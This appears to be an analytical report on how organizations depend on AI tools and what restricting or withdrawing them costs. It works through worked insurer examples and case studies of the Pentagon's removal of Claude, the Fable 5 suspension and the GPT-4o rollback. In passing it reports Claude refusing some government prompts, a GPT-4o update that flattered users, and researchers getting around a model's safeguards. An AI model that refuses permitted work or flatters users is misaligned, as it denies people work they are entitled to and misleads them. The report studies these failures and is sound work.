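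In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The workers' union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank admitted that the jobs were not redundant, apologized, and let the workers stay.

The financial cost of these reversals is hard to establish. Klarna's customers got worse service in the meantime, and the bank had to apologize publicly. But both companies were able to reverse their decisions, because the bank acted while the affected workers were still available and Klarna needed people for a job that many others could learn fairly quickly. Reversal would take much longer for work that requires years of training.

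The USDA's Natural Resources Conservation Service, which helps farmers protect soil and water, had 8,882 employees in June 2026, down from an average of 10,698 between 2020 and 2025. Farm Policy News' *Farmers Struggling to Get Services from Depleted USDA Workforce* reports that the agency planned to hire 272 people during the year, which would still leave it 346 short of its target. An assessor should therefore ask how long it would take to hire and train a replacement, and whether former employees would come back.

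### Testing the fallback

The most direct test is a timed drill in which people do real work without the component. The organization records how many cases each person finishes, how many errors they make and how many urgent cases miss their deadline. For dangerous work, the drill can use past cases with known outcomes. Otherwise, the component can keep running where the participants can't see it, so a supervisor can compare the results and step in if someone misses something serious.

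The results help set a minimum staffing level. In the earlier example, ten people could process 80 cases a day by hand, although the organization was accepting 150. If 50 of those 150 cannot wait, and each person can process 8 a day, seven people must be at work. If one in five is usually absent, the organization needs nine on its staff. If a drill shows that each person now manages only 6 cases a day, it needs nine at work and twelve on its staff, so ten is no longer enough.

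Only people who can still do the task should count toward that minimum. A simple record, with invented entries here, shows who they are.

| Employee | Last full day by hand | Cases finished that day | Serious errors in 20 test cases | Counts toward minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Last month | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| B | Last month | 4 | 6 | No, needs training |
| C | Three years ago | Unknown | Not tested | Not until tested |
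| D | Never | None | Not tested | No, needs training |

The organization can currently rely on only one of the four people a staffing chart would show here. The record should also show who could train the other three.

Regular manual work keeps people in practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator instead. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling work without AI and measuring performance separately with and without it. The loss of output can be small. If someone completes 15 tasks a day with AI and 8 by hand, working by hand one day in ten reduces their average output by about 5%.

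Rotation alone may not be enough, however. The Polish centers used AI in only about half of their colonoscopies during the second period, so their doctors had plenty of unassisted practice. If AI did cause the decline in detection, that practice did not prevent it. An organization that rotates manual work should still test the people who do it.

### How drills mislead

Announcing a drill gives people time to practise and lets managers pick a quiet day and schedule their best staff. Announcing a switch-off makes sense when the aim is to find hidden consumers, but it makes the staff look better prepared than they are. One compromise is to announce the month but not the day, and to choose the participants at random.

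A short drill can make people look slower or faster than they would be over a longer period. They may be slow for the first hour because they are remembering old steps, and speed up later. They can also put off breaks, email and training for an hour, but not for two weeks. A full day gives a fairer measure of speed, and a full week shows whether unfinished work is piling up.

Testing people only on easy cases can make the fallback look far better than it is. Suppose four cases in five take 30 minutes by hand and the fifth takes three hours. The average is 60 minutes, so a person can finish 8 cases in an eight-hour day. If a drill used only the easy cases, the estimate would be 16. The drill should therefore include hard cases in at least their usual proportion, along with some that the component handles badly. It still won't cover every emergency, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault,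 as Bainbridge pointed out. She recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses.

Small drills are much better at measuring speed than at detecting a modest loss of accuracy. An organization would need about 800 cases from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, from 28.4% to 22.4%. It would need fewer if every test case contained something to find, because a case with nothing to find can't show whether the person would have missed something.

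## Calculating what a restriction or withdrawal would cost

An organization that has estimated how much it depends on a component still has to decide what to do about the component's errors. It usually has options besides keeping the component or switching it off.

### From added checks to withdrawal

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what an AI developer can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. The developer can limit who uses the model, how often, for what purposes and with which features, or shut it down. The table sets these measures, and rollback, beside the steps a customer can take, from mild to severe.

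| Action | By the organization using the component | By the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Added checks | Have a person review some or all output | Filter out dangerous output automatically |
| Narrower uses | Keep the component away from high-stakes cases | Ban such cases in the terms of use, or cut the model's access to other tools |
| Fewer users | Limit access to trained staff | Block some customers, or cap everyone's requests per hour |
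| Rollback | Return to an earlier version | Move customers to an earlier version |
| Withdrawal | Switch to the fallback | Take the model off the market |

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) stresses that developers can combine these measures. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenario, a developer raises its hourly limit on prompts, and people then use the model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services. An organization that does safety-critical work should ask whether its supplier keeps a list of such customers and how to get on it.

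*Beyond Training* (2026) adds measures a supplier can take, including suspending a single customer and retiring one version on a published timetable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that customers may have to disable the affected application themselves. Because a supplier can impose restrictions the customer did not choose, the customer should estimate what each one would cost. If the customer runs its own copy of an open-weight model, the supplier cannot impose these limits, so the customer has to impose any restrictions itself.

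A milder action isn't always less disruptive. Checking every output can use up most of the time a tool saves, while withdrawing a tool that few people use may have almost no effect on the organization's work.

### The decision rule

Withdrawal pays if

harm avoided per month × months > (lost output per month × months to replace) + switching cost + rework and retraining

The months on the left are how long the harm would otherwise have continued. Lost output is the value of the work the organization can no longer do, minus any fees it stops paying. The figures on the right come from tracing what uses the component, testing another supplier and running drills with staff.

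The cost of restricting or withdrawing a tool does not include money already spent on it. If an organization paid $2 million to install a tool, it cannot get that money back by keeping the tool. The spending affects the calculation only through its lasting results, such as trained staff or software that would need rewriting.

The organization must subtract the replacement's errors from the harm avoided. Suppose a tool gets 4% of insurance claims wrong, people get 1% wrong, and a mistake costs $250 on average. Withdrawing the tool avoids three mistakes in every 100 claims, which saves an average of $7.50 per claim. If having people process the claims costs over $7.50 more per claim than using the tool, withdrawal costs more than it saves.

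A regulator who counts only mistakes will miss the expense of the fallback. deVadoss (2026) proves in *Conformance as a Distribution* that when the fallback fails less often than the system, a measure based only on failures will never rank withdrawal below keeping the system, however expensive the fallback is. So a fall in reported incidents doesn't show that a withdrawal was worthwhile. The proof is simple arithmetic, and deVadoss tested the result only on synthetic data.

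### An insurer's claims tool

Suppose an insurer uses such a tool to decide 4,000 claims a month, and it gets 160 wrong. At $250 each, these errors cause $40,000 of harm a month, including claimants' losses and the insurer's time spent on complaints. Withdrawing the tool would avoid $960,000 of harm over 24 months if the replacement made no mistakes.

In month 1 the claims handlers still work there and remember the old procedure, so the insurer could replace the tool in a month. By month 36 many of them have left and other systems use the tool's results. Replacing it would then take six months, and the insurer would lose much more output in each of those months than it would have in month 1.

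| | Month 1 | Month 36 | Month 36 with a good substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost output | $20,000 × 1 | $300,000 × 6 | $300,000 × 1 |
| Switching cost | $50,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Rework and retraining | $20,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Total cost | $90,000 | $2,700,000 | $900,000 |
| Monthly harm above which withdrawal pays | $3,750 | $112,500 | $37,500 |
| Gain or loss at $40,000 a month | +$870,000 | −$1,740,000 | +$60,000 |

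In month 1, 15 wrong claims a month would be enough to justify withdrawing the tool, but by month 36 it would take 450. The tool makes 160 mistakes a month throughout, so withdrawal goes from an easy decision to a very expensive one even though the tool has not improved.

A ready substitute makes withdrawal narrowly worthwhile again, but the $60,000 gain would disappear if the substitute got ten claims a month wrong.

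The insurer could also keep the tool running while it prepares the replacement. It would lose no output, but the harm would continue in the meantime. In month 36, without the substitute, a gradual replacement would cost $900,000 and avoid 18 months of harm, or $720,000. The net loss would be $180,000 instead of $1.74 million. With the substitute, a gradual replacement would cost $600,000 and avoid 23 months of harm, for a net gain of $320,000.

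If running both systems at the same time costs nothing extra, switching off immediately is better only when the monthly harm exceeds the monthly lost output. That was true in month 1, when the harm was $40,000 and the lost output $20,000, but not in month 36, when the harm was still $40,000 and the lost output had reached $300,000. Where mistakes can kill people, an organization may rightly refuse to weigh that harm against output.

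Replacing a model early costs much less if the supplier is going to retire it anyway. Suppose the supplier will shut the model down in 12 months and the replacement work takes six. The insurer will have to pay the $900,000 either way. Starting now instead of in six months would avoid $240,000 of harm and add only six months' interest on that money, about $36,000 at 8%.

### When other people bear the harm

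Suppose the insurer bears only a quarter of the harm, and claimants bear the rest. The insurer's share is $10,000 a month, or $240,000 over 24 months. It would still withdraw the tool in month 1, when withdrawal would cost $90,000. In month 36 it would keep the tool even with the substitute available, because withdrawal would cost it $900,000. Withdrawal would still leave the insurer and its claimants, taken together, $60,000 better off.

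Gradual replacement doesn't solve this, because it would cost the insurer $600,000 and save it only $230,000. The insurer would have to bear about 65% of the harm for gradual replacement to break even. Self-interest therefore led the insurer to the right decision while dropping the tool was cheap, but no longer did once the insurer depended on it.

Some mistakes may benefit the insurer, which keeps the difference when the tool underpays a claimant who never complains. To count this harm, someone has to recheck a random sample of decisions, including those that drew no complaint.

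*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the benefits of a new technology tend to be immediate and private, while its harms tend to come later and fall on many people. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) reports that some AI suppliers set non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility, which leaves their customers with the reputational and regulatory risk.

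O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer may hesitate to pull a model because it could lose customers to a less careful rival and its contracts may not clearly allow the interruption. They suggest writing such interruptions into contracts and requiring customers in high-stakes fields to keep fallbacks. Developers could also pool the losses from pulling a model, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, though they would need rules to keep out free riders.

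A regulator could make the insurer pay for more of the harm, or order it to withdraw the tool. To do either, the regulator would need to estimate the total harm, and the insurer holds most of the data.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, people can still change a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

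The insurer's costs follow this pattern, since the harm needed to justify withdrawal rises thirtyfold in three years. O'Brien and colleagues also expect dependence on AI models to worsen as more people use them for more sensitive work.

The other half of the dilemma applies less well to the insurer, because it could have learned about the mistakes in month 1. If experienced staff had rechecked 200 of the tool's decisions, they could have expected to find about eight mistakes at an error rate of 4%, compared with fewer than one at the rate where withdrawal just breaks even. A week or two of work would have shown whether the error rate justified withdrawal, while withdrawing still cost $90,000.

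Collingridge's argument therefore does not justify ignoring errors that a simple test would reveal. It applies better to harms that take time to develop, such as feedback loops or loss of skill. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that reliable information about AI risks may arrive only after intervention has become more expensive or less effective. It suggests that regulators should sometimes act on interim test results instead of waiting for precise probabilities.

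*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience, mainly in environmental and safety regulation. Regulation often came late but then caught up. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments began to clean them up, and controls became easier to justify as the methods improved and got cheaper. Late regulation worked best when a new technology did harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant. Wrong insurance decisions are also a familiar harm, and insurers already know how to audit them.

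Catching up works only if the damage in the meantime is reversible. An insurer can pay a claim late with interest, but a hospital can't undo a death from sepsis that its alarm missed.

The article also describes how, when nobody is sure how many fish people can safely catch, those who profit from fishing press for the optimistic estimate, and overfishing follows. Similarly, the managers who installed a tool may prefer a low estimate of its harm and a high estimate of the cost of withdrawing it, so someone with no stake in the tool should make both estimates.

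*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He recommended making decisions whose mistakes people can find quickly and fix cheaply. He also wanted people usually left out of such decisions to have a say. But Genus and Stirling note that he never explained how to identify everyone affected or make sure they had any influence. For example, claimants who don't know that software decided their claims are unlikely to ask for a say.

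### The value of keeping a choice open

An organization can try to estimate the value of flexibility. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness area that could not be restored once developed. If people expect to learn more about the benefits of preserving it, a calculation that ignores this learning understates the value of waiting. Economists call the amount it leaves out quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

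The insurer can still reverse its commitment, but doing so becomes very expensive. Suppose that from month 1 the insurer paid to test a substitute and keep some claims handlers in practice. If it wanted to leave in month 36, a gradual replacement would then take one month and cost $600,000, instead of six months and $900,000.

The value of this preparation depends on what the insurer might discover. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the tool turns out to do $100,000 of harm a month. Over 24 months, gradual replacement would gain $900,000 without the preparation and $1.7 million with it. The preparation is worth the difference, $800,000, if the harm appears, or $160,000 after allowing for the one-in-five chance. The insurer could therefore justify spending up to about $4,400 a month on it for the 36 months. If the possible harm were only $40,000 a month, the limit would be about $1,800.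 The preparation is worth nothing if the insurer never checks for harm or would do nothing about it.

These limits depend on guesses about the harm and its probability, which is Croy's main objection to Collingridge. Flexibility costs money, and early in a technology's life nobody can say how much of it is worth paying for. Croy proposes that developers include some easily corrected options instead of making every option easy to correct. For an AI component in a familiar task, an early test like the insurer's recheck of 200 claims can narrow the guesses.

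*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) takes a stricter position on AI systems that could escape human control. It says nobody should deploy them in a way that creates dependencies preventing a safe rollback or shutdown. If such a dependency appears anyway, the system must stop safety-relevant work until someone restores the ability to shut it down. The rule makes no allowance for cost, which makes sense where one failure could be catastrophic but would be excessive for a tool that drafts newsletters.

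Kim's study of retired models gives some idea of how much code flexibility requires. Projects that added a gateway or similar layer during a migration typically added 164 lines, while projects without one added 8. Projects that already had such a layer added 20, so it didn't visibly save code at the next migration, but projects that use one may be larger and harder to change.

An organization can also keep its choice open by starting small. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), by an author at a venture capital firm, uses a model to compare full deployment, a pilot and waiting. The result depends on how much of AI's future progress an installed system can use without a new installation.

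Here is a simplified version with invented figures. A tool costs $120,000 to install and is worth $100,000 this year. Next year's best tool will be worth $200,000. A company that installs now can capture only a fifth of the $100,000 improvement, so its tool will be worth $120,000 next year. Over two years it gains $100,000 by installing now, compared with $80,000 by waiting a year. If next year's best tool will instead be worth $300,000, installing now gains $120,000 and waiting gains $180,000, so faster progress makes it better to wait. But if the company's system could capture four fifths of the improvement, installing now would gain $240,000.

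Running a pilot is better than waiting if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Competition, which the model leaves out, may be why many companies don't wait. The model also assumes that a company can abandon a pilot, which can be hard if a small team has come to rely on it.

### When acting becomes cheaper

Organizations seem to get better at replacing components with practice, so longer use does not always make a component harder to restrict or remove. In Kim's study, the 85 projects that had gone through two or more model retirements typically switched models 45 days after the shutdown the first time and 22 days after it later times, though the sample is small.

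Reusable tests also make later moves cheaper. If another company develops a substitute, the cost of leaving can fall without any effort by the customer.

Organizations also learn from experience where the errors are, which can make a restriction much cheaper. Suppose that by month 36 the insurer knows that 120 of the 160 monthly mistakes occur in 400 water-damage claims. Sending those claims to people costs an extra $40 each, or $16,000 a month. If people get 1% of them wrong, this avoids $29,000 of harm a month, so the restriction is worthwhile even though a full withdrawal would lose $1.74 million. In month 1, without knowing which claims were risky, the insurer would have had to send all 4,000 to people, at a cost of $160,000 a month.

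The savings from this restriction go mostly to claimants, so the insurer may still refuse to adopt it. If the insurer bears a quarter of the harm, it would save $7,250 a month and spend $16,000.

Restricting the system also requires people who can still decide a water-damage claim. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that a fallback protects a company only if its staff remain competent and practice often enough. A company that finds that its fallback exists only on paper should treat that as a serious failing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that an organization may keep the legal right and the technical means to stop a system, yet find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative.

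### When withdrawal itself does harm

Withdrawing a component can hurt the people it was meant to protect. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries, but they don't estimate how many. They also note that relying on a fallback may be riskier than limiting AI's role from the start, for instance in decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

Even a good substitute can make things worse for a while. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of users who campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o, observes that people develop ways of working with one model that may not carry over to another that does the same job. The estimate for retraining should therefore include customers' time if they use the component directly.

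If the insurer switched off its tool in month 36 without a substitute, 1,000 claims a month would be late for six months, and each delay would cost the claimant $60. Claimants would lose $60,000 a month from delays, twice the $30,000 they had been losing from mistakes. They would be better off overall only after a year. The insurer should include these delays in lost output, and could reduce them by dealing with the most urgent claims first.

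Past mistakes also remain after a withdrawal. *AI Debris* (2026) proposes a procedure for removing a failed AI system. Its steps include preserving a record of the system's decisions, reviewing incidents and naming someone responsible for the remaining risk. In 36 months the insurer's tool would have made 5,760 wrong decisions among 144,000 claims. Finding and correcting them could be expensive, but the insurer owes claimants those corrections whether or not it keeps the tool, so the expense is not a reason to keep it.

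The insurer might keep the tool to avoid a review that would expose it to lawsuits. *AI Debris* suggests some legal protection for organizations that carry out such reviews, because without it, perhaps only those with the least to hide would volunteer.

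## What happened when AI models were withdrawn

In 2026, the Pentagon removed Anthropic's Claude after a dispute over what the military could use it for. In June of that year, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because officials feared that people would misuse them. These were the year's two most prominent withdrawals. They show the consequences of removing a model, but not how organizations respond to errors they know about, because the government acted for other reasons. The history of OpenAI's GPT-4o is more relevant to that question, because OpenAI withdrew one version over a fault in its behavior.

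### How the Pentagon came to rely on one model

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's security requirements for classified networks. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The military began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. That July, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

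A source told CBS News that Claude mostly sifted intelligence reports for patterns and summarized what it found (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Claude also ran inside the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting made by the software company Palantir. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than like an independent agent, and that it had no connection to weapons.

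Senior officials seem to have noticed the dependence almost by accident. After US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took it as a sign that the military could lose access to the model, or that the model might refuse a task during the next operation. He told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and described the leadership's reaction on a podcast as a "whoa moment" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

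By then the military had been using Claude for more than a year. Asking which other models could run on the classified networks would have revealed the problem sooner. Michael partly blamed Anthropic's rivals for being slower to send engineers to work alongside military customers.

### A dispute partly about reliability

In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person's decision. One of its reasons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to judge Claude's reliability for itself.

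The Pentagon had a different worry about reliability. It feared that Claude might refuse an order. This worry had some basis, because the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

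A remote shutdown was much less likely. The district court found that Anthropic had no access to Claude Gov once it was running on the government's systems, and that its monitoring there could record risks but not intervene. The model could still refuse requests, because that behavior had been trained into it.

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from military work, or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threat to compel supply suggests that the Pentagon could not easily do without Claude.

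Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products immediately, but gave the Pentagon six months to do so. The US went to war with Iran the next day, and the military kept using Claude in the war while officials were calling it an unacceptable risk.

### The order and its exceptions

In a memo dated March 6, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, formally instructed commanders to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. They were to start with systems supporting critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defense.

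Davies alone could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical activities that had "no viable alternative". Units also had to submit a plan for managing the risk. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that an approved unit could keep Claude beyond the deadline. The rule left a lot to Davies's judgment, because the systems due to be removed first were also the most likely to qualify for an exemption. It also became stricter over time, though its wording stayed the same, because each new model approved for classified work gave units another alternative.

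Contractors had the same 180 days, and then had to certify that they had complied. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that most would struggle to prove they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain. Open-source code that originally came from Anthropic could be anywhere in their software, which is the undeclared consumer problem on a national scale. Turner expected many requests for waivers.

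Government lawyers later described a narrower ban. In one of the two court cases that followed, they said it did not cover contractors' work for other customers. They also said it did not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a military system, according to the law firm summary *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A contractor that removed Claude everywhere in March may have spent money on work that the law didn't require. Finding out exactly which uses the order covers is worth doing before estimating the cost of a withdrawal.

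Within a week of Trump's order, Lockheed Martin, a large weapons maker, said it expected minimal disruption (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Its reason was that none of its work depended on a single language model supplier.

### What the Pentagon had to replace

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. But staff had to disconnect each use of Claude separately, and a replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take months.

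Replacing Anthropic's model in Maven, the Pentagon's AI software, was one of the bigger jobs. People had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks). A source told Reuters that Palantir would have to change the model and rebuild parts of the software (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 2026).

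Some Pentagon developers had also built agents to search large amounts of data and would lose them in the move, according to interviews published by Air Force Times (2026). One official said that staff were querying large datasets by hand, in programs such as Excel, which Claude used to do for them. This looks like a backlog, which is worse than an inconvenience but short of halted work, though the interviews don't show how big it was.

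The new models made different mistakes. Kahn, who studies automation bias, worried that the bias would increase for a while because people would keep checking for Claude's errors and miss the ones its replacement made. Experienced Claude users might be especially at risk, for the same reason as the doctor who had learned when to trust her old software.

Some staff delayed the switch. According to Air Force Times, one Pentagon technologist said that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline. Delaying could make sense for each person, since a settlement would make switching pointless. But if no settlement came, every workflow built on Claude during the delay would also have to be replaced.

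### How long the removal took

In March, Joe Saunders, who runs the security contractor RunSafe, told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude on its classified networks, if officials' accounts are right.

In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete, that Maven had switched "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 180-day deadline had passed on September 2, so about a tenth of the work was late or covered by exemptions. That tenth could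 be disproportionately important, because organizations often leave the hardest systems until last.

On October 11, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in a television interview that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models, with no effect on operations. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the military now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

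Both men had reasons to describe the move as a success. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar told his interviewer that customers' ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. "No operational impact" is also a narrow claim, because missions can go ahead as planned while analysts work longer hours and developers rebuild their tools. Judging by the interviews in March, this extra work did happen, but neither man put a figure on it.

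Several things probably made the removal faster than Saunders expected. The order came from the president, so security reviewers had a reason to review the replacements first. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the ban, and the Pentagon also brought in xAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon off Claude. A hospital leaving a supplier would have no presidential order behind it and might get less help, but it wouldn't need approval for classified networks.

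### Michael's view of the replacements

Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, regardless of any dispute with the supplier. He argued that because the leading model changes so often, a military tied to one company could end up with an inferior tool. He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either.

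In March, a contractor had told Air Force Times that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI and xAI had six months to improve their models, and Maven's users may have been comparing the latest ChatGPT with a Claude that was several months old. Michael was also summarizing other people's opinions and gave no survey or test results.

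Michael said the best choice depends on the mission. If each team builds its tools around its own favorite, the Pentagon could have several suppliers and still find each hard to replace.

One official who spoke to Vincent at the same conference said work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official blamed the government's platform for the difference. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI service, the official couldn't build agents or connect the model to an inbox. Adding Claude to that platform without those features might have helped very little.

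The Pentagon replaced one model with others, which is much easier than going back to people. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. Assuming eight-hour days and five-day weeks, AI cut the work from 4,000 hours to 4. Even if he exaggerated tenfold, no realistic number of planners could keep up the present pace by hand. The Pentagon could replace Claude within a year, but by these figures it could not stop using AI for this task without planning far fewer strikes.

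### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on March 26. The federal appeals court in Washington then refused to block the Pentagon's designation under the other law while it considered the case. The court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

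The final rulings also conflicted. On August 27, the California court held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It also said that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier, so winning did not give Anthropic its customer back. On September 25, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority was concerned that a heavily restricted model might stop working unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

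The rulings came too late to help the people managing the change much. The California decision arrived six days before the Pentagon's deadline, and the appeals court ruled when the work was nearly finished. If Anthropic eventually wins, the Pentagon will have built new workflows around other models, and returning to Claude will take more work. Organizations facing a disputed ban may have to decide long before they know who will win whether to prepare to leave or wait for a court.

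### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, after a report that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived.

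The order restricted only some users, but Anthropic switched off both models for all customers the same day. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A supplier that could verify its users might have kept most of them online, so customers with important systems have reason to ask whether their supplier can restrict some accounts and not others.

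Anthropic usually promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but these customers got none. The company itself may have had some warning. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Amodei to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that he had resisted.

Access returned in stages, starting with customers who were easy to identify and whose work the government considered important. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the order on both models on June 30, and Fable came back on Anthropic's own platforms on July 1, after 19 days. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

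When Fable returned, Anthropic had added a stricter filter, which it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This gives customers an automatic fallback, but one process may now run on two models. A company that had tested its work only on Fable would need to test it on Opus 4.8 too.

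Some users complained within days that Fable refused basic biology questions and more programming tasks than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Subscribers also objected that their plans would include Fable for only a few more days, after which they would pay per use. Anthropic extended the period to July 12. The new pricing may have been unrelated to the order.

Anthropic also agreed to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, share information about ways around the models' safeguards, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. As a result, customers can expect more testing before a release and perhaps fewer sudden withdrawals afterward.

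It is hard to say how much harm the suspension prevented. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including some from other companies, could do what the report described. If those results are right, switching off Fable removed little of the danger but also ended every other use of the model. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, though the government's AI testing center agreed that Fable's safeguards were very strong before and after the change.

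### What three days of use can show

Fable had been public for three days when Anthropic switched it off, so companies had little time to become dependent on it. A company that had spent all three days rewriting its prompts for Fable could return to the prompts and model it had used on June 8, and it would have wasted three days of work. It would also go without Fable's better results for 19 days, but it hadn't had them before June 9 either.

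Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Bove's article reports what customers used during the suspension or how much money they lost. Claude Opus 4.8 and rival companies' models were the obvious substitutes. Most customers had been using one of them that week, so they probably managed without much trouble. A few may have had trouble, such as any that had promised a client something only Fable could do.

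The suspension may have affected the partners using Mythos differently. Anthropic had given select companies an earlier version in April, so some had two months to build security work around this kind of model. If any of them had stopped looking for software flaws in other ways, the suspension would have left a gap in their defenses.

The case is better evidence of how quickly customers can lose a model. A government order can remove it from all of them in a day, regardless of the notice period in the supplier's contracts or retirement policy. If the same order had come after a year of use, customers would have had much more to replace in the same few hours. An organization can test whether it is ready for a sudden withdrawal by blocking its own access to a model for an afternoon without warning the team that runs the system.

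### GPT-4o and its users

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it became the standard model in ChatGPT. An update in April 2025 made it flatter users, praise their bad ideas, and encourage their anger and doubts. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days after fully releasing it, and finished in about a day. The rollback was quick because the previous version still existed and nobody had had time to build much around the new one.

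Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behavior felt slightly off, according to the company's own account published that May. The company had no specific test for flattery. Its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it.

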